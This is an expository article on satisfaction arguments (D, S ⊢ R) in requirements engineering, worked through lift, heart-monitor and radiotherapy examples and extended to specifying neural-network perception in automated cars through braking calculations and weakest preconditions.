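# How a specification and domain assumptions are used to argue that a system with a learned component is safe

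## System requirements, component specifications and domain assumptions

Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems engineering that deals with what effect a system should have on the world, and what has to be true of the world for it to have that effect. One of its basic tools is the satisfaction argument, which has the form "if the component meets its specification, and the environment is as assumed, then the system has the required property". Engineers developed it in the 1990s for ordinary programs such as lift controllers and telephone switches. They now use it for cars and aircraft that contain a neural network, where the required property is usually about safety, such as that the car does not hit a pedestrian.

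A component on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. A program that labels camera images does no harm until a vehicle acts on the labels in particular road and weather conditions. As Jackson (1997) describes in *The meaning of requirements*, the result can therefore be a disaster even when the hardware works and the program satisfies its specification, because the people who wrote the specification reasoned wrongly about the environment. Jackson distinguishes these failures from plain programming errors, for which his example is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

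### The machine and its environment

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, developed the vocabulary with Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories. Zave recalls that basic questions about control and the meaning of requirements puzzled them both, and that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood these better. They published an early joint paper, "Domain descriptions", at the start of the 1990s, and "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" presented the full framework in 1997.

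The framework divides the world into the machine and its environment. The machine is what developers build, in practice a computer with a program in it. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people observe and judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor and winding gear, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. For an avionics system, Jackson counts the airframe, the engines, the surrounding atmosphere, the runways and the pilot as environment. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, chose the word "machine" because "system" can mean the computer, the computer plus the equipment around it, or all of that plus the users. Here a system is the whole car or aircraft, and a component is a part of it with its own specification.

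The boundary between machine and environment depends on what the developer is building. Jackson notes that for the developers of an operating-system kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment. Similarly, an engineer can treat a single neural network in a car as the machine, and the camera, the brakes and the rest of the car's software as its environment.

The machine and its environment affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. When a lift controller turns the motor on, this is a single event in both the program and the motor switch. When the shaft sensor at floor 2 comes on, a bit in the computer's memory changes with it. The machine controls the first event and the environment controls the second. Most of what happens in the world is not shared. For example, the machine does not register a passenger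 who gives up waiting and leaves the lobby.

Customers mostly care about these unshared phenomena. They want the lift to come, but the controller has no direct access to the lift car's position. It can bring the car to the floor only because causal chains in the environment run from the motor switch through the winding gear to the car, and from the car to the sensor.

### What is given and what is wanted

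Jackson's *Software Requirements & Specifications* divides statements about the environment into two kinds, named after grammatical moods. Indicative statements assert facts, as in "You sing", and optative statements express wishes, as in "May you sing!" For a lift, an indicative statement describes how the equipment behaves regardless of what the controller does, while an optative statement describes what people want the controller to bring about.

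According to Jackson, both kinds of statement describe the environment with the machine installed and running, rather than one describing it before the machine arrives and the other afterwards. They differ in whether the environment or the machine guarantees that they are true. This matters when a new system changes its own surroundings. Jackson gives the examples of traffic patterns and human habits, which shift in ways that are hard to predict. An engineer who describes the old habits has written down a false assumption.

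Jackson put the relation between the statements as E, S ⊢ R, with E for environment. The form that teachers now use, for instance Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, is

D, S ⊢ R

and they call it the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. R is the system requirement, a condition on the world that people want to hold, stated without reference to the insides of the machine. D is the set of domain assumptions, which are statements about the environment that engineers take to be true whatever the machine does. S is the specification, a statement of what the machine must do at its interface with everything else. The turnstile symbol ⊢ means "entails", so the whole line is the claim that anyone who grants D and S can deduce R. Jackson insists that the deduction must use no further knowledge of the environment. If it needs some, that knowledge belongs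 in D.

Like R, S states what we want to be true, but Jackson and Zave require it to mention only shared phenomena, constrain only those that the machine controls, and state its conditions only in terms of what has already happened. A programmer can then build the machine from S without knowing anything about lifts.

*From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's essay on Jackson's work, uses the term "satisfaction argument" and sorts the statements in D by how far one can rely on them. Its example is an automatic car handbrake. Some statements follow from laws of nature. Others are hypotheses that will usually hold, such as that nobody uses the handbrake below −50°. Others are expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, so somebody may have to write procedures or train people to make it true.

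### The lift example

In Jackson's lift example, the requirement is to bring the car up to a floor. The domain assumptions are four properties of the equipment, and the specification is the controller behaviour that follows from them.

| Letter | Statement |
|---|---|
| R | The car rises to the requested floor and stops there. |
| D1 | The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor is on with its polarity set upwards. |
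| D2 | The car can move only vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next. |
| D3 | The up-sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. |
| D4 | When the motor goes off during a rise, the car travels a further 8 inches and halts. |
| S | Set the polarity upwards and turn the motor on; when the up-sensor at the requested floor comes on, turn the motor off. |

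R is about the position of the car, which the machine does not share, while S is about the motor switch and the sensor, which it does. When the machine turns the motor on, the car begins to rise (D1) and has to approach the floor from directly below (D2). The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches short of the floor (D3), and a machine that satisfies S then turns the motor off. The car coasts up another 8 inches (D4) and stops 8.25 − 8 = 0.25 inches below the floor. R therefore holds, provided that a step of a quarter of an inch counts as stopping at the floor.

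Even this small argument needs two facts that the table does not contain. Read literally, D3 gives the positions where the sensor is on but leaves open whether it is off everywhere else. If it also came on when the car was two feet down, a machine that obeyed S would stop the car between floors. The calculation also assumes that switching is instantaneous. The car comes to rest half an inch below the top of the sensor's range, so if the machine reacts after the car has moved more than half an inch, the car will leave that range. The permitted delay depends on the car's speed, which is not among the four properties. Jackson presents the four as a selection, but a complete D would have to include both facts.

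If the brake wears and the car coasts 9 inches instead of 8, it halts three quarters of an inch above the floor. The machine has not changed and still satisfies S, so testing the program against S cannot reveal the fault, which is in D4.

For some requirements, no S exists. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No machine can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because no button or sensor identifies which passenger has left. The environment has to be changed. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) similarly describes adding sensors that detect whether anyone is actually waiting at a floor. These turn something private to the world into something the machine shares, but they cost money and are not fully accurate. A camera with a neural network is a sensor of this sort, used for a very difficult detection task.

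### Learned components and the loop they sit in

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from a programmer's instructions. In *RE for AI*, Berry (2021) calls the result of teaching a machine-learning program with real-world data a "learned machine". In cars and aircraft, the learned component is usually a neural network for perception, which takes in an image and outputs an estimate, such as the position of a pedestrian or of the runway's centre line.

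That estimate feeds a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Easterbrook describes this cycle using a model that the software engineer David Parnas devised for control systems. Sensors measure quantities in the world, such as an aircraft's altitude or ground speed. Software computes a response, and actuators then change other quantities, such as the angle of the wing flaps or the thrust of the engines. More thrust accelerates the aircraft, which changes the speed that the sensors measure next. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions affect its later measurements. In a car, the camera takes an image, the network detects a pedestrian ahead, a planning program decides to brake, the brakes slow the car, and the camera takes the next image a little further along the road at a lower speed. If the network misses the pedestrian, the car keeps its speed, the next image shows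 the pedestrian closer, and the car has less distance in which to stop.

Missed images may be harmless or fatal, depending on how many occur in a row and on the speed, the brakes, the road surface and what the pedestrian does. Engineers therefore call safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system in its environment rather than to any single component. Godfrey and colleagues give a simpler example, a traffic light. The specification is that the light never shows green to crossing directions at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The specification entails the requirement only if one also assumes that drivers obey the law and that their cars work.

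Domain assumptions hold in some places and fail in others. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to a password, on the assumption that people remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. That may be true in an office but false in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember their own. A designer can knowingly accept such an assumption and restrict where people may use the system. For automated vehicles, this restriction is called the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather and so on) in which the system should work. It could include a restriction to motorways in dry weather. The restriction to dry weather makes it more credible to assume, in D, that the tyres grip well enough to stop the car in the distance the planner allows.

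A safety case presents all this so that people outside the project can examine it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) covers assurance cases in general, which may concern any important property, and divides the task into four claims: the requirements capture what the customer intends, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements given the assumptions, and the implementation satisfies the specification given the assumptions. The third claim is D, S ⊢ R, which can be proved even if the assumptions are false or the component does not meet its specification.

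For the lift controller, Rushby's fourth claim is the easiest to establish, because the specification is short and a programmer can check the program against it at a desk. For a neural network, even writing the specification S is difficult. Van Lamsweerde's handbrake controller relies on the assumption that a software variable reads "up" exactly when the engine speed is physically rising. If a camera and a network replace that sensor, the matching assumption is that the network reports a pedestrian exactly when one is there. No engineer would accept that as a given, so it has to be replaced by a weaker, more exact requirement on the network, and no one knows how to define "pedestrian" in terms of the pixels the network receives. Berry reports that AI specialists shrug when he asks them how to write a specification for deciding whether an AI performs its task correctly.

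A network is usually checked against its specification with measures such as those Berry (2021) lists: precision (the share of reported pedestrians who are real), recall (the share of real pedestrians that the network reports), or agreement with human judges. Whether the network meets its specification is then an empirical question, not a logical one. In the lift example, only D was an empirical matter. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum keeps the ordinary definitions of verification and validation for an AI subsystem and its interfaces, but says that the work needs more than conventional methods.

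Suppose the learned component achieves a recall of 99 per cent on a large set of test images. R concerns a moving car over a whole journey, but the recall figure is an average over separate images that no braking or steering has influenced. It does not show whether the missing one per cent is scattered harmlessly or falls on consecutive images of the same child. The argument D, S ⊢ R also does not cover an S that is true only most of the time. Van Lamsweerde remarks that probabilistic requirements make satisfaction arguments much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

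## When the argument is valid

An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. A satisfaction argument is valid if R is true in every conceivable situation where D and S are true. Validity alone does not make a car safe, since the argument may rest on a false claim about the road. But if the argument is invalid, the car may hit the pedestrian even if every component meets its specification and the road is exactly as the engineers assumed.

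### Entailment and implication

Michael Jackson warns against reading the turnstile in D, S ⊢ R as the ordinary implication D ∧ S ⇒ R ("if D and S, then R"). An implication can be true because of a fact that nobody wrote down. For example, suppose a monitor sounds a buzzer when a hospital patient's heart stops, and D leaves out whether anyone is near enough to hear it. In a well-staffed ward, it may be true that if the monitor meets its specification, a nurse learns that the heart has stopped, but only because of the staffing. Jackson argues that such an implication, unless it is true by logic alone, is another assertion about the environment. Once it is added to D, someone who knows the ward can check it.

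Entailment requires R to follow logically from D and S, so R must hold in every conceivable ward that fits D, including one with nobody at the nurses' station. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021), which uses Jackson's formula for systems with AI components, explains entailment as provability, meaning that anyone who assumes the premises can prove the conclusion. Many authors still write ⇒, but they claim the implication for every possible behaviour of the machine and its environment, which in practice is equivalent to entailment.

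Searching for counterexamples can reveal the unwritten facts. In the talk *how to prevent disasters*, MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2010) works through an interlock for a power source behind a door. The requirement is that nobody touches the source while it is live. The assumptions in D are that nobody can touch the source unless it is exposed, closing the door covers it, opening the door makes a sensor stop reporting "closed", and an "off" command cuts the power. The controller must send "off" when the sensor stops reporting "closed", and may send "on" only while it reports "closed".

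This argument was missing two assumptions, which Jackson discovered by entering it into Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches for cases where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. The tool found a first case because nobody had written down that the source starts out covered and without power. After Jackson added that assumption, the tool found a second case, in which the operator opens the door and touches the source before the controller has cut the power. He then added the assumption that no touch comes within one time step of the door opening, and the tool checked 2,366 cases without finding a counterexample.

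Both repairs added an assumption to D. The second concerns how quickly a hand moves compared with the controller, and it is false if the controller is slow. When the check fails, Jackson's scheme also allows the engineer to reduce the goal or change the design. Adding an assumption takes the least work at first, but somebody must later show that it holds. Alloy searches only up to a chosen size, so finding no counterexample is weaker evidence than a proof.

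Even a valid proof can have a premise that nobody noticed. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives the example of binary search, a standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list. Jon Bentley and others had proved it correct. Many years later, Joshua Bloch investigated a bug report about his own version in Sun's Java library and found that it failed on very large lists. The program adds two positions in the list, and their sum can exceed the largest whole number that the computer can represent. The proof assumed that this would not happen, which was reasonable when computer memories were too small to hold such a list.

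### The obligations in the reference model

In "A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications" (2000), Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave set out what a complete argument must establish. Their example is the heart monitor. The requirement R is that a nurse receives a warning if the patient's heart stops. The equipment has a sensor for sounds from the patient's chest and a buzzer at the nurses' station. The domain knowledge is that the chest falls quiet when the heart stops and that a nurse is always close enough to hear the buzzer. A suitable specification S is that the buzzer sounds whenever the chest is quiet.

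In the model, each phenomenon is controlled by either the environment or the machine, and is either visible to the other or hidden from it. The environment controls the heartbeat and the nurse, which the machine cannot detect (eₕ, with h for hidden), and the chest sounds, which the machine can detect (eᵥ, with v for visible). The machine controls the buzzer, which people can hear (sᵥ), and its internal record of the sensor data, which they cannot see (sₕ). D and R may refer to anything except that internal record, while S may refer only to the chest sounds and the buzzer. The machine consists of a program P and the platform M that runs it. The table uses D where the article uses W (for "world"). The letter e covers all the environment's phenomena, and s all the machine's, both hidden and visible, over a whole history. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

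| | Obligation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall adequacy | ∀e,s (D ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R) |
| 2 | Consistency of the domain knowledge | ∃e,s D |
| 3 | Relative consistency of the program | ∀eᵥ [(∃eₕ,s D) ⇒ (∃s (M ∧ P)) ∧ ∀s (M ∧ P ⇒ ∃eₕ D)] |
| 4 | Adequacy of the specification | ∀e,s (D ∧ S ⇒ R) |
| 5 | Relative consistency of the specification | ∀eᵥ [(∃eₕ,s D) ⇒ (∃s S) ∧ ∀s (S ⇒ ∃eₕ D)] |
| 6 | Correctness of the program | ∀eᵥ [(∃s S) ⇒ (∃s (M ∧ P)) ∧ ∀s (M ∧ P ⇒ S)] |

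The goal is overall adequacy, which means that the nurse gets the warning in every history that fits the domain knowledge D, the platform M and the program P. Consistency requires that D describe at least one possible history. Relative consistency requires that the machine have a response to any chest sounds that can occur according to D, and that every response it may give be compatible with D. Requiring only that D, M and P can all hold together on some occasion would be too weak, because a patient whose heart never stops would satisfy that.

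The last three formulas divide responsibility between the buyer and the seller of the monitor. The buyer, who knows about hearts and nurses, is responsible for the consistency of D, the adequacy of S and the relative consistency of S. The buyer is also responsible if the nurse is absent. The seller, who knows about computers, is responsible only for the correctness of the program. For any input to which S allows some response, the program must respond, and only in ways that S allows.

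The division is safe only if overall adequacy follows once both have done their part. Take any history in which D, M and P hold. Its chest sounds are possible according to D, so by (5) S allows at least one response to them. This is the condition under which (6) binds the seller, so the program's actual behavior satisfies S. Since D and S both hold, R follows by (4).

The relative consistency of the program follows from (5) and (6) alone. By (5), S allows at least one response to any chest sounds that D allows. By (6), the program then has a response, and all its responses satisfy S. By the second half of (5), each of these responses is compatible with D, as (3) requires. A closing remark in the article seems to swap the two derivations, attributing (1) to the formulas that yield (3) and vice versa. That cannot be right, because deriving (1) requires (4), the only one of the three formulas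 (4), (5) and (6) that contains R.

### Premises that contradict one another

The argument can be empty if S is not relatively consistent. Suppose the person who writes D copies the sentence "the buzzer sounds only while there is sound from the chest" from the manual of an older monitor, whose buzzer beeped in time with the heart. S requires the buzzer to sound when the chest is quiet, which D now rules out.

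The new D is consistent, since a patient with a beating heart and a silent buzzer satisfies it. The program does exactly what S requires, so the seller has met (6). Formula (4) also holds. If the chest is quiet, S requires the buzzer to sound and D rules it out, so no history with a quiet chest satisfies both. The heart keeps beating in all the remaining histories, so the promise about what happens when it stops is vacuously true. Overall adequacy holds for the same reason. The same reasoning would also prove that no nurse is warned when the heart stops.

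Only (5) fails among the obligations that the buyer and the seller are responsible for. Under D, the chest can fall quiet, but the response that S requires cannot occur, whatever the heart and the nurse are doing. The program gives that response, so (3) fails too. Logicians call a statement vacuously true when it holds only because nothing meets its conditions. A tool that looks for counterexamples reports success here, so Daniel Jackson lists inconsistent axioms among the reasons an analysis may find no flaw.

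A related mistake can occur with learned components. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the satisfaction argument to machine learning, points out that learned behaviour depends implicitly on assumptions about training distributions and operating environments. An engineer who makes the assumption explicit may write "inputs follow exactly the training distribution" into D, because statistical guarantees for networks often need a similar assumption. This passes the consistency check in (2), because a world with roads, weather and pedestrians in exactly the proportions of the data set is conceivable. But no car will ever drive in such a world, so the guarantee is true but useless. Checking the formulas cannot reveal this, because it involves comparing the premises only with one another and not with real driving conditions.

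Such an assumption can also make D contradictory. Suppose D treats successive camera images as independent samples and also contains the car's laws of motion. Under those laws, each image shows nearly the same scene as the one before, from slightly further along the road. The two assumptions cannot both hold, so an engineer can derive any safety property from them.

### The dependability case

To rule out a useless guarantee, somebody has to look at the world as well as the logic. Daniel Jackson's work on dependability cases organises this. A dependability case is the same kind of document as a safety case, but it can concern any critical property, such as never billing a customer the wrong amount. It has to answer three questions, which match the last three of Rushby's four claims:

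- Do S and D together imply R?
- Does D hold?
- Does the code meet S?

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an American expert committee, recommends the same division. It says the distinction "is not a pedantry" and cites the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 even though its software met its specification. The two questions also need different people to answer them. Checking that the code meets the specification S is in principle completely formal, so a machine could do it. Domain experts have to confirm the facts about the real environment that determine whether the requirement follows from S.

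The committee wants developers to state the properties and assumptions precisely, and to quantify how far people will rely on each property. A railway signal might be allowed to show a wrong "stop", which causes a delay, once in 10,000 hours, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. The statement "the system keeps aircraft apart" would leave out the limits of a collision-avoidance system that works for any two aircraft approaching each other at less than Mach 1. At Mach 2 its alerts would come too late, and with a third aircraft, resolving one conflict might create another.

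According to Daniel Jackson, a case should leave no gaps for outsiders to fill, and checking it should take them much less effort than building it took. The case can rely on assumptions if it makes clear who will justify them. For example, a hospital can undertake to train its staff. Jackson is suspicious of assumptions that only make the analysis easier and that nobody can justify, such as the assumption that a C program never reads beyond the end of an array.

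He also cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of fatal accidents that investigators attributed to software. Coding errors were a cause in only 3 per cent of them, and problems with requirements and usability were far more common. The figure covers past accidents with conventional software, and Jackson acknowledges that it may partly reflect success in improving code. Even so, it suggests that the argument rarely fails at the step that gets much of the researchers' attention, checking code against S.

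### Trusted bases

Answering the three questions for every part of a large system would take a great deal of work. The amount of work needed depends on the trusted base, which Kang and Jackson define in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases* as the set of components that establish a requirement however the rest of the system behaves. It can include people and physical equipment as well as software. An engineer has to show that the trusted base is sufficient, which is a matter of validity, and that each component in it deserves confidence.

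Kang and Jackson's example is copying a file from one computer to another. In a simple design, the trusted base includes everything: the transfer programs, both file systems and the network. In the alternative, the sending program also computes and sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The receiving program stores the file, reads it back, computes the hash again and reports an error if the two hashes differ. This check detects corruption in the network and the receiver's file system, so both leave the trusted base. But the requirement is weaker, since the system now guarantees only a correct copy or an error message. The sender's file system stays in the trusted base, because if it supplies a corrupted file, the sending program computes a matching hash for the corrupted version. Kang and Jackson at first thought it had left too, and found the mistake through formal analysis.

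### A door in a radiotherapy room

*A Lightweight Code Analysis* (Near, Milicevic and colleagues, 2011) builds a dependability case for the proton therapy system at Massachusetts General Hospital. The case covers one property: if someone opens the treatment-room door during a session, the system must insert the beam stop, a physical block that ends the irradiation. The software has about 250,000 lines of C code in several hundred files.

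The researchers first broke the requirement down into a chain of properties, each belonging to one part of the system. Opening the door makes its sensor send a signal, a control unit turns the signal into a message, other programs pass the message on, and finally a command moves the beam stop into place. The properties of the door sensor and the beam stop are domain assumptions, and those of the programs are specifications. They then used Alloy to check that these properties together imply the requirement.

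They then had to show that the code meets its specification, which meant showing that a call to the function that reports the open door always leads to a call to the function that inserts the beam stop. Their tool follows the path between the two calls and tries to determine which way the program will go at each branch. If it can't, and one way leads straight to an error, it follows the other and records a side condition that must hold for the program to stay on the path. In other undetermined cases, it stops and prompts the user. Where the code is missing, as with a commercial messaging library, the user states what the call should do, and the tool records the side condition that the call does not crash. If all the side conditions hold, the code meets its specification.

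One of the system's developers supplied the 12 facts that the tool needed, such as that the machine is irradiating when the door opens. The tool then took 45 seconds and had to examine only 1,026 lines in 17 files. It left 20 side conditions, which the researchers sorted into four groups: event logging, calls to standard system functions, message building, and shared data or external equipment.

Near and colleagues found no evidence of bugs, but the side conditions showed that the safety function relied on parts of the software that don't seem critical. The program wrote a log entry before it inserted the beam stop, so a full disk could prevent the insertion. The code also read shared data that less critical code could change at any time. All code with access to that data therefore counts as safety-critical, and the study did not analyse it.

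The researchers recommended logging the event after inserting the beam stop, using a safer library for handling text, and perhaps building a separate communication path for emergencies. The first two are small changes that remove side conditions that would otherwise need proof. An independent hardware system backed up the software throughout to protect patients.

The method does not handle timing or programs that run at the same time, so it could not show that the beam stop arrives soon enough. It also depends on the developer's 12 facts being correct. Even the answer to the question about the code depends on a domain assumption, "the disk is not full", which the researchers discovered only by reading the program.

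### When the code is a trained network

Replacing the code with a trained network doesn't change whether S and D imply R, because the deduction depends on what the component does, not how engineers built it. People who know the environment still have to confirm D. But whether the component meets S has to be assessed again. In the hospital software, a reviewer could follow one path from the door to the beam stop and list what it relied on. A network passes its input through layers of arithmetic with fitted numbers, and no line of that arithmetic corresponds to "a pedestrian is present".

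Daniel Jackson ran into this problem when he turned to autonomous cars. In *Certified Control* (2021), he, Richmond and colleagues give two reasons why they could not verify a perception network as they would a program. The network had no clear specification, which is the same problem as defining a pedestrian in pixels, and the verification methods of the time could not handle networks of that size. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gets round the missing specification by working out what the rest of the system needs from the network. However, it still describes formally checking that the network and its sensor meet this need as infeasible, because the network is complex and the sensor and the random conditions around it are hard to model.

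That second difficulty goes back to Michael Jackson's rule that developers must be able to show that a machine can satisfy S without appealing to properties of the environment. "Sound the buzzer when the sensor reads below this level" follows the rule, but "Report a pedestrian whenever one is within 50 metres" breaks it, because the link between a person on the road and the pixels in an image depends on the light, the lens and the person's clothes. Whether the network meets the second specification therefore depends partly on the world. An engineer can follow the rule by moving the link into D, for instance by assuming that pedestrians on the road look like those in the test images. But that comes close to the assumption about the training distribution, and somebody has to show that it holds where the car will drive.

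Testing runs into the same difficulty. According to Daniel Jackson's figures, a developer who wants 99 per cent confidence that a program fails on at most one input in a thousand needs about 5,000 tests without a failure. The developer must also claim that the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use, which is another claim about the environment. Even then the result is weak for a car, because if a camera takes 30 images a second, one failure in a thousand allows an average of one failure about every 33 seconds.

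The other option is to remove the network from the trusted base. In the design of Jackson and colleagues, the complex software must supply sensor readings as evidence that the road ahead is clear, and a small separate program checks them. For an obstacle detector that uses laser range measurements, the checker took 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162, and the researchers proved the checker correct by hand. That controller contained no machine learning, and they tried the design on a one-tenth-scale model car. The sensors stay in the trusted base, and the check guarantees only that nothing above a certain height and width is within stopping distance, so a tall, thin obstacle could still be there.

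## Deriving the component's specification from the system requirement

Engineers who want to put a neural network into a car usually have a system requirement R, such as that the car does not hit a pedestrian, and some knowledge of the brakes and the road, but no specification for the network. They have to work out from these what the network must do for R to follow. This takes only arithmetic when the physics is simple enough.

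### A car and a stationary pedestrian

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The requirement R is that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. The domain assumptions D are that the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more and that full braking starts within 0.5 seconds of the trigger.

The engineer works backwards from the point where the car must have stopped. A car that brakes from speed v at constant deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops, which here is 15²/12 = 18.75 m. In the half second before the brakes take hold, it travels another 7.5 m. The trigger must therefore come while the pedestrian is at least 26.25 m away.

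That is a condition on the true distance, but the software has only the detector's estimate. If braking triggers at a reported 30 m, the car can tolerate an overestimate of up to 30 − 26.25 = 3.75 m. The engineer might allow 2 m and keep the other 1.75 m in reserve. S then requires that the detector overestimate the distance by at most 2 m and that braking trigger at a reported 30 m. If S holds, the pedestrian is at least 28 m away when braking triggers and the car needs at most 26.25 m, so R follows.

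The reserve is smaller than it looks because the detector works on separate images. At 30 images a second, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 0.5 m between estimates. If one report is just above 30 m, braking has to wait for the next image, when the pedestrian may be only 27.5 m away. At ten images a second that distance falls to 26.5 m, which is still enough, but at five it falls to 25 m and the car stops too late. S therefore has to include a minimum image rate. It also has to count a missed pedestrian as an infinite reported distance, since otherwise a detector that reports nothing would meet the limit on overestimates. Finally, 28 m is enough only up to about 15.6 m/s, or 56 km/h, so some other part of the car has to keep it from exceeding that speed.

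Vaicenavicius and colleagues, in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), study a general form of this example. The car brakes when the estimated distance falls below a threshold c, and it needs a distance b to stop. They call c − b the buffer and count the estimates the detector is certain to produce while the car crosses it. With a buffer of 3.75 m and 30 images a second, the count is seven. If any of them is below the threshold, the car stops in time. An engineer could therefore write a weaker S that tolerates up to six bad estimates in a row.

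### When an assumption changes

On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 4 m/s². It then needs 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 m to stop. R fails even though the detector and the trigger still meet S, so no test of the detector against S could reveal the failure. Even if the detector reports the distance exactly, the car reaches the pedestrian at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

The engineer could have the car brake at a reported distance of 38 m, if the detector is still accurate to 2 m at that range. The engineer could also limit the car's speed to 13 m/s in the wet, or exclude wet roads from the operational design domain.

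*From Failure to Alignment* sorts such repairs by whether they revise S, D or R, and tests several of them on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The original detector missed children so often that the car hit them in every run of the failing scenarios. Retraining it on 1,000 labelled examples of children eliminated the collisions in normal weather. Another repair left the network unchanged and altered the control logic, so that the car braked gently from 30 per cent confidence and fully above 85 per cent. The car then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. Both repairs revise S, which in this framework covers the control logic as well as the network.

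A larger network was more accurate but did not remove the failures at short distances. The researchers attribute this to its longer processing time, but another cause seems more likely, because the difference was only 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 15 m/s moves 2.4 cm.

### The weakest precondition

The limit of 2 m is enough for R but stricter than necessary. A detector that reports a pedestrian at 70 m who is really at 60 m violates S but causes no harm. To find exactly what R requires of the detector, an engineer can use the weakest precondition, an idea from the theory of program correctness. A program's weakest precondition for a desired result is the set of all starting points from which the program is certain to achieve that result. If a program adds 1 to a number and the desired result is "at most 10", the weakest precondition is "at most 9". It is the weakest because every other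 sufficient condition, such as "at most 5", rules out starting points that would have worked.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, apply this to a system that senses, plans and acts. They use the letter S for the set of safe states. With K in its place, to keep it apart from the specification, their condition on the perception component is

(∀x ∈ K) perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(K)

| Symbol | Meaning |
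|---|---|
| K | The set of safe states of the environment |
| x | The current state, which is the input to perception |
| ∀x ∈ K | "For every safe state x" |
| perception(x) | The component's output in that state, for instance a list of objects with their positions and speeds |
| controller | The software that plans and carries out an action, and so changes the environment |
| wp(controller)(K) | The weakest precondition: all outputs from which the controller's action leaves the environment in K |

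If the condition holds and the car starts in a safe state, it is in a safe state after one cycle of sensing and acting, and so after every later cycle. This argument requires K to contain only states from which the car can still stop in time. Excluding collisions from K is not enough, because a car travelling at 15 m/s and 10 m from the pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but no report from the detector can prevent the collision.

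In the braking example, a car that has not yet started to brake is therefore in K if the pedestrian is at least 26.25 m away. Suppose the detector processes 30 images a second and the car keeps braking once it has begun. While the pedestrian is at least 26.75 m away, the car can travel another half metre before the next image and remain in K, so any report is acceptable. Between 26.25 and 26.75 m, only a report of 30 m or less is acceptable. R requires nothing else of the detector. A detector that always reports a distance of zero would also satisfy R, but the car would brake at once and make no progress. To rule that out, the engineer needs a second requirement that limits needless braking, which also endangers the traffic behind.

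The example also shows that the set of acceptable outputs depends on the true state, whereas the formula uses the same set for every x. A report of 40 m is correct when the pedestrian is 40 m away and fatal when the pedestrian is 26.5 m away. Rueß and Burton mention in a footnote that the two sides of the formula are in different languages, one about the environment and the other about the component's representation of it, but the formula does not connect them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which connect the two by giving each true state its own set of permitted outputs.

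The method lets different teams develop the detector and the controller separately. If the controller changes, the detector's specification still suffices if the new controller can safely handle every output that the old one could. In symbols, wp(controller)(K) must lie inside wp(controller′)(K), where controller′ is the new version. Rueß and Burton print this inclusion the other way round, which cannot be right. Suppose the new controller starts braking at a reported 28 m instead of 30 m. It safely handles fewer outputs, so it meets the printed condition. But a detector that is within its 2 m limit may report 28.4 m when the pedestrian is 26.4 m away, and the car then brakes too late.

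Rueß and Burton describe these as initial ideas that still need testing on demanding real systems. The braking example has one distance and one speed, whereas a car in a city has dozens of moving objects around it and a planner that weighs many options. Computing the weakest precondition for such a planner is feasible only with a greatly simplified model. If the controller also directs the sensors, or is itself a trained network, a single backward step isn't enough, although in some cases algorithms can synthesise suitable assumptions.

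### From crash rates to missed frames

In industry, the derivation is often missing. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies, who found it difficult to specify requirements in advance, break them down and trace one to another. Part of the reason is that driving rules concern what the car does and, according to *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023), generally do not apply to the part of the software that only senses. Developers use sets of labelled images in place of a specification, and these take no account of which errors are dangerous. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) say that a performance specification for perception should instead give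 a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario. The braking example has all of these, but only because it has a single scenario.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for deriving a component's specification from the system requirement. The researchers found that safety cases for automated cars had a system level, about the whole car, and a unit level, about the network tested by itself, with no argument connecting them. For example, one published template included the sample claims that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them, but nothing showed how the second figure affects the first. Salay and colleagues add a linking level in which every step is a calculation, so that uncertain evidence, such as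 test results, enters only at the bottom of the argument.

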